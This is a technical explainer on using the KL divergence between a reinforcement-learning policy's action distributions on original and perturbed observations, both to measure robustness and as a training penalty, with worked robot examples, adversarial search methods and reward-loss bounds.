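# The KL divergence between a policy's action distributions on original and altered observations, as a robustness measure and as a training penalty

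## Policies, observations and the divergence between two action distributions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. It chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a probability for each available action. A small change to the image can shift those probabilities substantially, even when nothing in front of the camera has moved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's action probabilities for an observation and for an altered copy measures this shift. Researchers use it to measure how robust a policy is, and also in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proposed reducing the divergence during training so that an agent with faulty or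 tampered sensors loses less reward.

### A robot in a corridor

A small robot drives along a corridor to a charging dock. The robot is the agent and the corridor is its environment. At every time step, the robot receives a camera image, which is the observation, and takes one of two actions: driving forward one metre or stopping for that step. Each action earns a reward of 1 if the robot reaches the dock, −1 if it hits a crate, and 0 otherwise.

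The return is the total reward over a run, with each reward weighted by γ to the power k, where k is the number of steps before it arrives. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives later rewards less weight. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step, so with γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, an agent has a horizon of about two seconds.

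A stochastic policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action a when the agent observes s. Suppose the robot observes an image of a clear corridor, and its policy assigns 0.90 to driving on and 0.10 to stopping. The robot samples its action from these probabilities. The greedy action is the one with the highest probability, which here is driving on.

Strictly, s stands for the state of the environment, and the simplest models assume that the observation reveals the state completely. Real camera images do not (Murphy points out that one picture of a door could come from many places in a building), but work on robustness mostly still uses s for both the true state and the unaltered observation, and ŝ for an altered observation. The robot chooses its action based on ŝ, but what happens next depends on that action and the true state s. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car whose satellite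 positioning is slightly off. The car plans a route that would be sensible from its measured position, but runs into a wall because it is actually somewhere else.

A perturbation changes the observation but not the true state. The perturbation set B(s) contains all the altered observations allowed for s. It might contain every image within a small distance of the original, or only a few chosen edits. Without a limit on the set, an adversary could replace the image with anything and make almost any policy fail.

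Suppose the only allowed perturbation is dimming the image. On the dimmed image, the policy assigns probability 0.60 to driving on and 0.40 to stopping. If the dock is 15 metres away along a clear corridor and γ is 0.99, the robot's nominal return, which is its expected return on unaltered images, is about 0.85. If an adversary dims the image at every step, the robot takes longer to reach the dock and its expected return drops to about 0.78. This is also the worst-case return, because dimming is the most harmful perturbation available to the adversary.

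### Putting a number on the change

The KL divergence from the original distribution to the altered one is

D_KL(π(·|s) || π(·|ŝ)) = Σₐ π(a|s) ln( π(a|s) / π(a|ŝ) )

For each action, one takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the original observation to its probability under the altered one, then multiplies by the probability under the original observation. The sum over all actions is the KL divergence in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. When the same policy produces both distributions, this divergence is the perturbation KL.

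| Action | Original | Altered | Ratio | Log of ratio | Weighted by original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.405 | 0.365 |
| Stop | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −1.386 | −0.139 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.226 |

So the perturbation KL is 0.226 nats. Individual terms can be negative, as the term for stopping is, but the sum is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

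Swapping the two distributions changes the result. The sum is then weighted by the altered probabilities, which gives 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.90) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.10), or 0.311 nats. The difference comes mostly from stopping, which the dimmed image makes four times as likely. That fourfold change is weighted by 0.10 in the first direction and by 0.40 in the second. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, and a reported value means little unless the reader knows which distribution came first.

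Total variation distance is simpler and does not depend on the order of the two distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which here is (0.30 + 0.30)/2, or 0.30. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If one links the random draws from the two distributions so that the actions match as often as possible, they differ with a probability equal to the total variation distance. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses this fact in one of its proofs. In this example, the robot's action could therefore be the same with and without the dimming in 70% of steps.

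Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is the sum of −p ln p over the actions, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For two actions, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The robot's distribution has an entropy of 0.325 nats on the original image and 0.673 nats on the dimmed one, which is close to the maximum.

Watching whether the robot's action changes is not enough, because a stochastic policy can choose different actions even when the observation is unaltered. Two independent draws from the original distribution disagree 18% of the time, while a draw from the original and a draw from the altered distribution disagree 42% of the time. Comparing greedy actions removes this noise but misses the effect, since driving on is the greedy action for both images. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy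 Distribution Perspective* (2025) argues that attacks on robot controllers that work from a single sampled action fail to capture how vulnerable the whole distribution is. Its own attack compares full distributions, but measures their overlap with the Bhattacharyya distance rather than the KL divergence.

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between two distributions by the square root of half their KL divergence. For the robot, the KL divergence of 0.226 gives a bound of √(0.226/2) ≈ 0.336, slightly above the true distance of 0.30. Total variation distance is the same in both directions, so the KL divergence in the other direction, 0.311, also bounds it, at 0.394. Some papers, including one by Schulman and colleagues, use a looser form without the half, which would give a bound of 0.476 for the KL divergence of 0.226.

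The inequality matters because the known guarantees about lost reward start from total variation distance, but KL divergence is often easier to compute, which is why Zhang and colleagues switch to it. A small KL divergence forces the total variation distance to be small, but the converse is false. For example, if a policy gives (0.99, 0.01) on one image and (1, 0) on another, the total variation distance is 0.01, but the KL divergence from the first to the second is infinite because the second distribution rules out an action that the first allows.

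Pinsker's inequality is also uninformative once the KL reaches 2 nats, because its upper bound is then at least 1, which every pair of distributions satisfies. For that range, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, whose upper bound is the square root of 1 − exp(−KL) and stays below 1 for any finite KL. At 3 nats this bound is 0.975. At the robot's 0.226 nats it is 0.450, which is looser than Pinsker's bound.

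### Two other uses of the same formula

In reinforcement learning papers, "KL" usually refers to something other than the perturbation KL, though the formula and much of the notation are the same.

One common use is in trust-region training, which improves a policy in small, controlled steps. The method of Schulman and colleagues estimates how good a new policy would be from the states that the old policy visited. That estimate is reliable only while the two policies behave alike, so each update must keep the KL from the old policy to the new one, averaged over those states, below a limit δ. Their theory required the limit at every state, but they used the average as a practical substitute. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) then used Pinsker's inequality to show that limiting the average also limits how much performance an update can lose, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017)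 built a training method on a guarantee of this kind. The same idea is now used with language models, where a prompt takes the place of the state. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the KL between successive versions of a model on the same prompt.

The other use is in fine-tuning language models with human feedback. A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores the language model's answers, and training raises the score. To keep the model near its starting point, training also subtracts from the score a multiple of the KL divergence between the model and a frozen reference model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) conditions both distributions in this term on the same prompt x. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from which training began, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human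 Feedback* (2025), though an earlier checkpoint can also be used.

| Quantity | First distribution | Second distribution | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-region KL | Old policy on s | New policy on s | The policy |
| KL to a reference model | Model in training on prompt x | Frozen reference model on prompt x | The policy |
| Perturbation KL | Policy on s | Same policy on ŝ | The input |

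The first two KLs compare different policies on the same input, whereas the perturbation KL compares a single policy's action distributions on an original and an altered input. A low value of one kind is not evidence of a low value of another. Before fine-tuning, a language model has a KL of zero to its reference on every prompt, but its answers may still change greatly when someone rewords the question. Conversely, a policy whose actions don't depend on its camera input has a perturbation KL of zero when that input is altered, however far the policy has drifted from its predecessor.

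There is still a mathematical link, because a fixed policy combined with a fixed rule for altering observations acts like a single new policy that reads unaltered observations. The robot with the dimmed camera behaves exactly as a more hesitant robot with a good camera would. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they apply tools developed for two policies in *Constrained Policy Optimization* to one policy under perturbation.

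### Relevant and spurious features

A policy should respond to the relevant features of an observation, which are the parts that the right action depends on. It may also respond to spurious features, which are correlated with the right action in the training data but do not determine it. A policy that relies on a spurious feature fails when that correlation no longer holds.

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) built a robot task with one relevant feature and one spurious feature. A robot arm must take a target book from a shelf. It should pull vertically if another book lies on top of the target, and horizontally otherwise, so the stacked book is the relevant feature. The training demonstrations showed the two motions equally often, but each motion appeared more often with a certain background colour, so the background is the spurious feature. A policy trained to copy these demonstrations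 succeeded in 44% of 25 trials with the white background, which had mostly appeared with horizontal pulling. It often pulled horizontally even though a book lay on top, and that book fell.

Success rose to 84% when they reselected the demonstrations to exclude those their method had identified as causing the failures (horizontal pulls in front of white). Twenty-five trials is a small sample, but the gap is wide, and the change in the demonstrations suggests that the background caused the failures.

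*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies language-model agents that choose between tools such as a web search. It calls a cue in the question spurious if the cue's presence raises the probability of a tool beyond what the task warrants. An agent may run a needless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so its success rate would not reveal the problem. The paper therefore gives the agent each question with and without the cue and compares the probabilities of the tool. This again compares one policy on two inputs, but uses the probability of a single action instead of the whole distribution.

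The usefulness of a figure like 0.226 nats depends first on whether it predicts lost reward. In the clear corridor, the dimmed image causes some needless stops and lowers the robot's return by about 0.07. If a crate is in the way and dimming lowers the probability of stopping from 0.90 to 0.60, the perturbation KL is again 0.226 nats, but a collision becomes four times as likely at that step. The figure's usefulness also depends on whether it reveals spurious features, since the robot may hesitate because it learned to rely on the brightness of the walls, or merely because a dim picture is harder to read. Training the policy to reduce the figure may also be unsafe, because the surest way to reach a perturbation KL of zero is to give the same action probabilities whatever the camera shows, even when there is a crate ahead.

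## How the divergence is computed and what its size means

The 0.226 nats in the corridor came from one camera image and one alteration. To score a whole policy, an evaluator repeats the calculation on many observations:

1. Run the policy and record a sample of its observations.
2. For each observation s, choose an altered copy ŝ from the perturbation set B(s).
3. Feed s and ŝ to the policy separately and record both action distributions.
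4. Compute D_KL(π(·|s) || π(·|ŝ)).
5. Combine the values into a mean, a quantile or a maximum.

### Collecting observations and querying the policy

The recorded observations show where the policy usually goes. If the corridor is nearly always clear, few frames will contain a crate. A perturbed robot may also stray into places that never appear in frames from ordinary runs.

Only the observation should differ between the two queries. A simple check is to feed the policy the same observation twice, which should give a KL of exactly zero. If it doesn't, the network probably still has randomness switched on, such as dropout, which randomly disables units and is usually meant only for training.

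When a policy has memory, the evaluator also has to choose which observations to alter. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng et al., 2026) trains a robot arm to push pegs into tight holes using force sensors in its fingertips. The policy network is recurrent, so each action depends on earlier readings as well as the latest one. To measure the sensitivity of a single decision, an evaluator could alter only the latest reading and keep the memory fixed. Altering every reading lets the effect build up, which is closer to what a faulty sensor would do.

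The KL also depends on where the perturbation enters. The arm smooths its force signal by adding a quarter of each new reading to three quarters of the previous smoothed value. This does not reduce a constant sensor error, but Ma and colleagues calculate that it cuts the variance of independent noise to one seventh. For small noise, the expected KL is proportional to that variance, so noise added at the sensor produces about a seventh of the KL that the same noise would produce if added after the smoothing.

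With a finite list of actions, step 4 is the sum from the corridor example. Very small probabilities can round to zero and make the computed KL infinite when the true value is finite, so it is safer to work with log-probabilities throughout. If the distribution has no convenient formula, one can sample actions from π(·|s) and average the log of the probability ratio. That estimate is noisy and can be slightly negative, even though the true KL is never negative.

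### Mean, quantile or maximum

Suppose the evaluator records 1,000 frames. In 985 of them the corridor is clear and dimming gives a KL of 0.001 nats. The other 15 show a crate and give 2 nats. The mean is 0.031 and the median is 0.001, while the 99th percentile and the maximum are both 2. Someone who saw only the mean or the median would conclude that dimming hardly affects the robot.

The maximum depends on a single frame and can only rise as the sample grows, so maxima from samples of different sizes are not comparable. A high quantile is steadier. Zhang and colleagues use the maximum over all states in their theory, but their training method replaces it with a sum over the states the agent visited, which is easier to optimise.

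When B(s) contains more than one altered observation, the divergence for each state can be either an average or a maximum over the set. An average over random members estimates the effect of ordinary noise, while the maximum estimates what an adversary could do. A phrase like "mean KL" is therefore ambiguous, since it could refer to the mean over states of the maximum or to the mean over both states and altered observations.

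### Choosing the perturbation

Random noise takes the least computation and is a reasonable model of an imperfect sensor, but it is a poor guide to the worst case. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested agents on Atari video games by changing each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. In Space Invaders, an ordinarily trained agent averaged 2,836 points on unaltered frames, 2,846 with random changes, and 63 when an algorithm searched for damaging changes.

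Fixed transformations, such as dimming by 30% or rotating by five degrees, are easy to interpret and can be repeated exactly for every policy, but the result covers only the transformation chosen. Feature edits change only one part of the observation. They can still be large in pixels, since repainting a wall alters thousands of them, and they are the natural choice for testing what the policy relies on. Ma and colleagues made such an edit by setting the arm's force readings to zero and keeping every other input, though they measured success rates rather than a divergence.

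A search looks for the observation in B(s) that gives the largest KL. Its result depends heavily on the size limit ε and the units ε is measured in. For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues applied the limit to normalised sensor readings. In their Atari tests, they allowed changes of one brightness level, a quarter of Wang's limit. For small perturbations, quadrupling the size multiplies the KL by about sixteen.

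### The local form of the divergence

That factor of sixteen comes from a Taylor expansion. Write the altered observation as ŝ = s + δ. Let gₐ be the gradient of ln π(a|s) with respect to the observation, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the log-probability of action a, and let Hₐ be the matrix of second derivatives. Then

ln π(a|s+δ) ≈ ln π(a|s) + δᵀgₐ + ½ δᵀHₐδ

The KL is the average of ln π(a|s) − ln π(a|s+δ) over actions drawn from π(·|s). Writing E for that average gives

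KL ≈ −δᵀE[gₐ] − ½ δᵀE[Hₐ]δ

Since gₐ equals ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s), its average is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the first term disappears. For the same reason, E[Hₐ] equals −E[gₐgₐᵀ]. What remains is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀF(s)δ, where F(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) gₐgₐᵀ

F(s) is the Fisher information of the action distribution with respect to the observation. (Trust-region methods also use a Fisher matrix, but take the derivatives with respect to the network's weights.) *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) used this expansion for image classifiers, where class labels take the place of actions. Each eigenvalue of F measures how sensitive the output is to changes along its eigenvector. In this approximation, δ and −δ give the same KL, so slightly dimming an image gives about the same value as brightening it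 by the same amount.

With two actions the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the probability of driving on and z = ln(p/(1−p)) its log-odds. Then

KL ≈ ½ p(1−p)(Δz)²

Dimming the robot's image moved p from 0.90 to 0.60, a change of −1.79 in log-odds. The approximate formula gives a divergence of 0.144 nats, but the true value is 0.226, so the approximation is poor for a change this large. For a log-odds change one-tenth as large, it gives 0.00144 nats against a true value of 0.00152, an error of about 5%.

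The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the same small shift in log-odds scores about 250 times lower for a very confident policy. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interpret low values at confident outputs as a sign of a stable region. That is fair for small perturbations, but F(s) describes only the immediate neighbourhood of s, so it cannot show whether a larger perturbation would take a confident policy to a point where its probabilities change quickly.

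### Why random noise misses the worst direction

If the limit applies to the overall length of δ, the worst small perturbation lies along the eigenvector of F(s) with the largest eigenvalue. For an image with d pixels, F(s) is a d × d matrix, but its rank is less than the number of actions K. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this to find the eigenvector from a K × K matrix, which is tiny for most sets of actions.

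With two actions, F(s) has only one direction along which the KL changes to second order. Random noise spreads evenly over all d directions, so on average it produces 1/d of the KL that a perturbation of the same length produces along that one direction. For a 100 × 100 pixel image, this fraction is 1/10,000. With K actions, it is at most (K−1)/d, which is still very small.

This also affects estimates made without access to the network's gradients. Zhang, Li and colleagues estimate the largest eigenvalue from outputs alone by moving the input slightly back and forth in random directions and recording the change in log-probabilities. On a set of medical images this gave 0.0056, against 5.95 with gradients. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs, it gave 0.0032, against 0.73. The medical images still had the higher value, but the ratio between the two datasets fell from about eight to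 less than two. The output-only estimates may be good enough for a rough ranking, but they can't replace the worst-case value.

Their results also depend heavily on how the eigenvalues are averaged. They scored four image classifiers on 500 pictures each, once by the mean of the largest eigenvalue and once by the mean of its reciprocal. A vision transformer ranked as more robust than a ResNet18 on the first score but less robust on the second. A third network, VGG16, had a reciprocal score of 97,686, hundreds of times that of any other, yet one standard attack still succeeded against it 56% of the time. A few very confident outputs can dominate a mean of reciprocals because their eigenvalues are close to zero.

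When the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in the tests by Wang and by Zhang and colleagues, the eigenvector is generally no longer the worst perturbation, because the adversary can change every pixel by the maximum amount.

### Searching for the largest divergence

Searches usually increase the perturbation KL by following its gradient with respect to ŝ. The KL is zero at ŝ = s and can't be negative, so the original observation is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. A search that starts there and only follows the gradient therefore never moves. Close to s, the gradient is about F(s)δ.

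One remedy is to start the search from a slightly perturbed observation. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* adds Gaussian noise scaled by 0.001 to the observation, then takes 50 or 100 steps. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient in each coordinate, so even a very small gradient can start the search. Starting along the top eigenvector would also work.

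Zhang and colleagues start at s itself but add fresh random noise at every step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. They found ten steps sufficient for training. With either remedy, the search may stop at a local peak, so the value it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. A low value may therefore mean that the policy is stable or that the search was weak. Using more starting points and more steps helps show which explanation is right.

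Zhang and colleagues also use convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with looser constraints that are easier to solve. This gives an upper bound on the divergence over all perturbations in the set, and the version they chose takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. The bound can be far above the true maximum. If a search finds a perturbation with a divergence of 0.3 nats and the relaxation gives a bound of 5, the true maximum could be anywhere in between.

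A search for the largest KL does not distinguish between changes that strengthen the policy's original preference and changes that weaken it. Raising the robot's probability of driving on from 0.60 to 0.90 gives a KL of 0.311 nats, although it only strengthens the robot's existing preference. Wang's search instead maximises the cross-entropy −Σₐ π(a|ŝ) ln π(a|s), which grows as the altered policy moves probability to actions that are unlikely under the original policy. Its gradient at s is usually not zero. The next section covers how much reward the policy loses under KL-maximising perturbations.

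### Continuous actions

Robots often choose from a continuous range, such as a speed or a steering angle. The policy then usually outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for a Gaussian distribution. If μ̂ and σ̂ are the values for the altered observation, the perturbation KL is

KL = ln(σ̂/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̂)²)/(2σ̂²) − ½

The KL divergence over several independent action dimensions is the sum of the divergences for each dimension. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses this sum to compare an old and a new policy. The sum tends to be larger for a robot with six joints than for one with two, so scores for different robots should be compared with care.

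If the standard deviation doesn't depend on the observation, the formula reduces to

KL = (Δμ)²/(2σ²)

Suppose the corridor robot chooses a speed, and dimming lowers its mean from 0.5 to 0.4 metres per second. The KL is 0.5 nats with σ = 0.1, 2 nats with σ = 0.05, and 0.125 nats with σ = 0.2, though the mean speed drops by 0.1 metres per second in all three cases. Training can therefore lower the KL by raising σ, a problem that a later section discusses.

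Ma and colleagues use the same standard deviation σ for all observations in their arm's policy, so altering an observation changes only the mean action. For small changes, Δμ is approximately JΔo, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the mean action and Δo is the change in the observation. Substituting this into the KL gives the local form again, with F = JᵀΣ⁻¹J, where Σ is the covariance matrix. When σ depends on the observation, the KL can be large even if the mean stays the same. Halving σ from 0.1 to 0.05 gives a KL of 0.81 nats, and doubling it to 0.2 gives 0.32 nats.

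The real robot arm carries out the policy's mean action instead of sampling, so the policy's σ has no effect on what the arm does but would still affect the KL. The policy outputs six numbers, but the controller ignores two of them because it holds the gripper's roll and pitch fixed. A KL computed from the network's output would include changes in those two numbers, even though they don't affect the arm's motion.

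Policies often pass a Gaussian sample through the tanh function to keep actions within limits. *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* (2026) points out that tanh leaves the KL between two such policies unchanged, because it is reversible and applies to both. Clipping can lower the KL because it turns every action beyond a limit into the same action, which cannot be reversed.

### How large is large?

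The KL divergence alone is hard to interpret because its size doesn't show whether the greedy action changed. If a perturbation changes the robot's probabilities of driving and stopping from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the KL is only 0.0008 nats, but the greedy action changes from driving to stopping. If it changes them from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.90, 0.10), the KL is about 0.10 nats, 125 times as large, and the greedy action is still driving.

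Whether this is a defect depends on how the robot chooses its actions. If it samples from the policy, the KL ranks the two changes sensibly, because the first affects at most 2% of its decisions while the second makes stopping a hundred times more likely. If it always takes the most probable action, the first change reverses its behaviour and the second has no effect.

If altering even one observation reduces an action's probability from a positive value to zero, the mean KL over all observations becomes infinite. Evaluators can avoid this by giving every action a small minimum probability, but the score then depends on the minimum. For example, if an action's probability falls from 0.01 to zero, that action contributes about 0.09 nats to the observation's KL with a minimum of 10⁻⁶ and about 0.23 nats with a minimum of 10⁻¹².

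Deterministic policies are the extreme case. If a robot with continuous actions outputs exactly 0.50 for one image and 0.49 for another, the two distributions don't overlap, so the KL is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, the same as for 0.50 and −0.50. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise with a chosen standard deviation σ to both actions. If the actions are a distance d apart, the KL is then d²/(2σ²), which is the squared distance scaled by a factor that depends on the evaluator's choice of σ. For small d, the total variation distance is about 0.40 d/σ. (They print twice this coefficient because their proof omits the factor of ½ in the definition.) Reporting d itself avoids the arbitrary choice of σ.

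Scores from policies with different entropy are not comparable either. Doubling the corridor robot's log-odds on every image sharpens its probabilities but leaves its greedy actions unchanged. The KL for the dimmed image rises from 0.226 to 0.312 nats. On another image, where dimming moves the original policy's probability from 0.9975 to 0.9933, sharpening lowers the KL from 0.0018 to 0.00003 nats. Because sharpening raises the score on some images and lowers it on others, no fixed adjustment can correct for entropy.

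### Other distances

Three measures besides total variation appear in this work. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The Bhattacharyya distance is −ln Σₐ √(π(a|s)π(a|ŝ)), which is also symmetric but is infinite when the distributions do not overlap. The greedy-flip rate is the share of observations for which the alteration changes the most probable action.

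| Original → altered | KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Bhattacharyya | Greedy action flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) → (0.60, 0.40) | 0.226 | 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.067 | No |
| (0.51, 0.49) → (0.49, 0.51) | 0.0008 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| (0.999, 0.001) → (0.90, 0.10) | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.033 | 0.043 | No |
| (0.99, 0.01) → (1, 0) | infinite | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | No |

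The last row is the worst of the four changes by KL and the mildest by total variation. For small changes that do not rule out any action, the Jensen–Shannon and Bhattacharyya values are both about a quarter of the KL, as in the second row, so all three measures carry the same information. Total variation grows in proportion to the perturbation, while the other three grow with its square.

*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks* compared four of these objectives in its search: Bhattacharyya, KL, Jensen–Shannon and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between actions. On a simulated car that had to press buttons, the Bhattacharyya version reduced the reward most for every number of steps tried. This is weak evidence that Bhattacharyya is a better measure than KL, because for Gaussian policies with a fixed standard deviation it is exactly a quarter of the KL. The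 two gradients then have the same sign, so both searches should take the same path from the same start. Bhattacharyya could have a real advantage only if the standard deviation varied with the observation.

The greedy-flip rate is the natural measure for agents that always take the highest-valued action, such as those trained by Q-learning. Their KL is always zero or infinite, while their total variation distance is 0 or 1 and averages to the flip rate. Zhang and colleagues also report the share of actions that convex relaxation guarantees will not flip under any allowed perturbation. This share was zero for ordinary Q-learning agents in all four Atari games they tested, and 100% in Pong for an agent trained with their method. The bounds may be too loose to give a guarantee, so a share of zero doesn't mean that every action can be flipped.

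### The 2022 measurement on Atari games

Wang's study includes an early large-scale measurement of this kind, on Boxing, Space Invaders and Carnival. Wang compared agents trained in the ordinary way with agents trained on perturbed frames to find out why the second group learned more slowly. For each game he took 50,000 random states. In each state he ran the cross-entropy search for seven steps from each of 50 random points within the pixel limit, which gave 50 perturbed action distributions. He then computed the KL for all 2,500 ordered pairs of these distributions and kept the largest value.

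The ordinary agents still showed large divergences once training had converged. The agents trained on perturbed frames showed large divergences halfway through training and hardly any at the end. Wang presents these results as histograms and gives no summary figures in the text. He attributes the slow learning to the starting point of the search, which can change the perturbed policy considerably even when the network's weights stay the same, while the training algorithm relies on the policy changing gradually.

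These values measure how much the outcomes of different searches disagree with each other. They are not the perturbation KL, because none of the pairs includes the unaltered observation. If all 50 searches pushed an agent to the same wrong action with the same probabilities, the result would be zero. A large value is more informative, because if two perturbed distributions are far apart in total variation, at least one of them must be at least half that far from the original. The measurement is therefore good evidence that the ordinary agents were unstable, but weaker evidence that the others were stable. The scores are more convincing evidence of stability, since the Space Invaders agent trained on perturbed frames still averaged 2,558 points under the same search.

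### What to report with a score

Anyone who publishes a perturbation KL should state:

- how the policy acts in use (by sampling, by its mean or by its greedy action), and its entropy or standard deviation on the test observations;
- how many observations the score covers, and whether they come from perturbed or unperturbed runs;
- the perturbation set, with its size limit, its units and the point in the processing where the change enters;
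- how the perturbation was chosen and, for a search, the objective, starting points, number of steps and step size;
- whether a claimed maximum is a lower bound from a search or an upper bound from a relaxation;
- which distribution comes first, and whether the unit is nats or bits;
- for continuous actions, which dimensions the sum includes and whether it comes before or after clipping;
- any minimum probability used to avoid infinite values;
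- how the values were combined, both within each state and across states, with at least one high quantile next to any mean;
- the greedy-flip rate or, for continuous actions, the change in the mean action in physical units.

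## How far a change in the action distribution predicts lost reward

In the corridor, the same divergence of 0.226 nats was nearly harmless when the way was clear but dangerous when a crate was in front of the robot. To find out what a divergence can guarantee about lost reward, Zhang and colleagues first defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process, a formal model of an agent whose observations are tampered with.

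### The state-adversarial decision process

An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ. Zhang and colleagues add the perturbation set B and an adversary ν. At every step, the adversary replaces the agent's observation of the true state s with some ν(s) from B(s), but does not change s.

Other models of robustness change different parts of the problem. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state but the transition probabilities can vary, which suits a robot whose mass or friction differs from the simulated value. In a two-player Markov game, the opponent's moves alter the true state. Models of partial observation fix the probability of each observation in advance, so they describe sensor noise but not an adversary that picks the worst reading.

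For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is itself an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary's actions are the altered observations in B(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. With a small number of states, one can solve it exactly by repeating this update for every state:

V(s) ← min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The values converge to the policy's worst-case return from each state. The solution also shows that randomness would not help the adversary, because one of its best strategies always makes the same replacement in the same state.

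### A three-state example

Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, form a ring, and the agent can either stay in its current state or move to the next. It receives a reward of 1 for leaving S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100. The adversary can make any state look like any other.

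| Policy | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Move on in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 100 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in every state | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 from S₁, 100 from S₂ or S₃ | Same as nominal |
| Always move on | 33.67 from S₁, 33.00 from S₂, 33.33 from S₃ | Same as nominal |

The policy in the top row is optimal when the observations are true. The adversary makes its every action wrong by showing S₂ when the agent is in S₁, and S₁ when the agent is in S₂ or S₃. The coin-tossing policy ignores its observations, so its perturbation KL is zero and the adversary has no effect on it.

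Any deterministic policy that uses both actions earns nothing under attack, because the adversary can always show it a state that triggers the wrong one. The other two deterministic policies always take the same action, and each does worse than the coin toss from at least one starting state. Without an adversary, for any stochastic policy there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. Under attack, no policy in the example is best from every state, because an agent that keeps the full 100 from S₂ and S₃ has to stay whatever it sees, and then it earns nothing from S₁.

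The coin-toss policy loses no reward under attack, but its return is only 50 even without one. A divergence can at most predict the gap between nominal and worst-case return, so a poor policy can also have a low divergence.

Suppose a policy between these extremes picks the right action for the state it sees with probability q, where q is at least 0.5. Its nominal return is 100q and its worst-case return is 100(1 − q), so it loses 100(2q − 1). That loss is exactly 100 times the total variation distance between its action distributions for S₁ and S₂. At q = 0.6, the perturbation KL is 0.081 nats and the return falls from 60 to 40.

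### From a small divergence to a small loss

In other environments the relation is not this neat, but Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss. Let R_max stand for max|R|, the largest absolute reward for a single step. The argument runs as follows:

1. Under a fixed adversary, the policy π behaves like another policy π′ that reads true observations. The loss is therefore the difference in return between π and π′.
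2. A theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* limits this difference by the sum of two terms. One covers the different rewards that π′ would earn in the states that π visits, and is at most 2R_max/(1−γ) times the average total variation distance between the policies. The other covers the different states that π′ goes on to reach, and is at most 2γR_max/(1−γ)² times the same average.
3. The adversary has to choose from B(s), so the distance in each state is at most the largest distance over B(s).

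Adding the two terms gives

nominal return − worst-case return ≤ 2R_max/(1−γ)² × E[ max over ŝ in B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)) ]

Here TV is the total variation distance, and E is an average over the states that π visits when its observations are unaltered, with earlier steps weighted more heavily because of the discount.

This version comes from *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), which corrects the original constant. Zhang and colleagues had printed 2(1 + γ/(1−γ)²)R_max, omitting a factor of 1/(1−γ) from the term for different rewards. At γ = 0.99 the correction raises the constant from 19,802 R_max to 20,000 R_max, so it hardly matters in practice.

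The other change, which matters more, is that Andam and colleagues replace the original bound's maximum distance over all states with a weighted average over visited states. If the distance is 0.5 in states that carry a thousandth of the weight and zero everywhere else, then at γ = 0.99 the maximum limits the lost reward to 10,000 R_max and the average limits it to 10 R_max.

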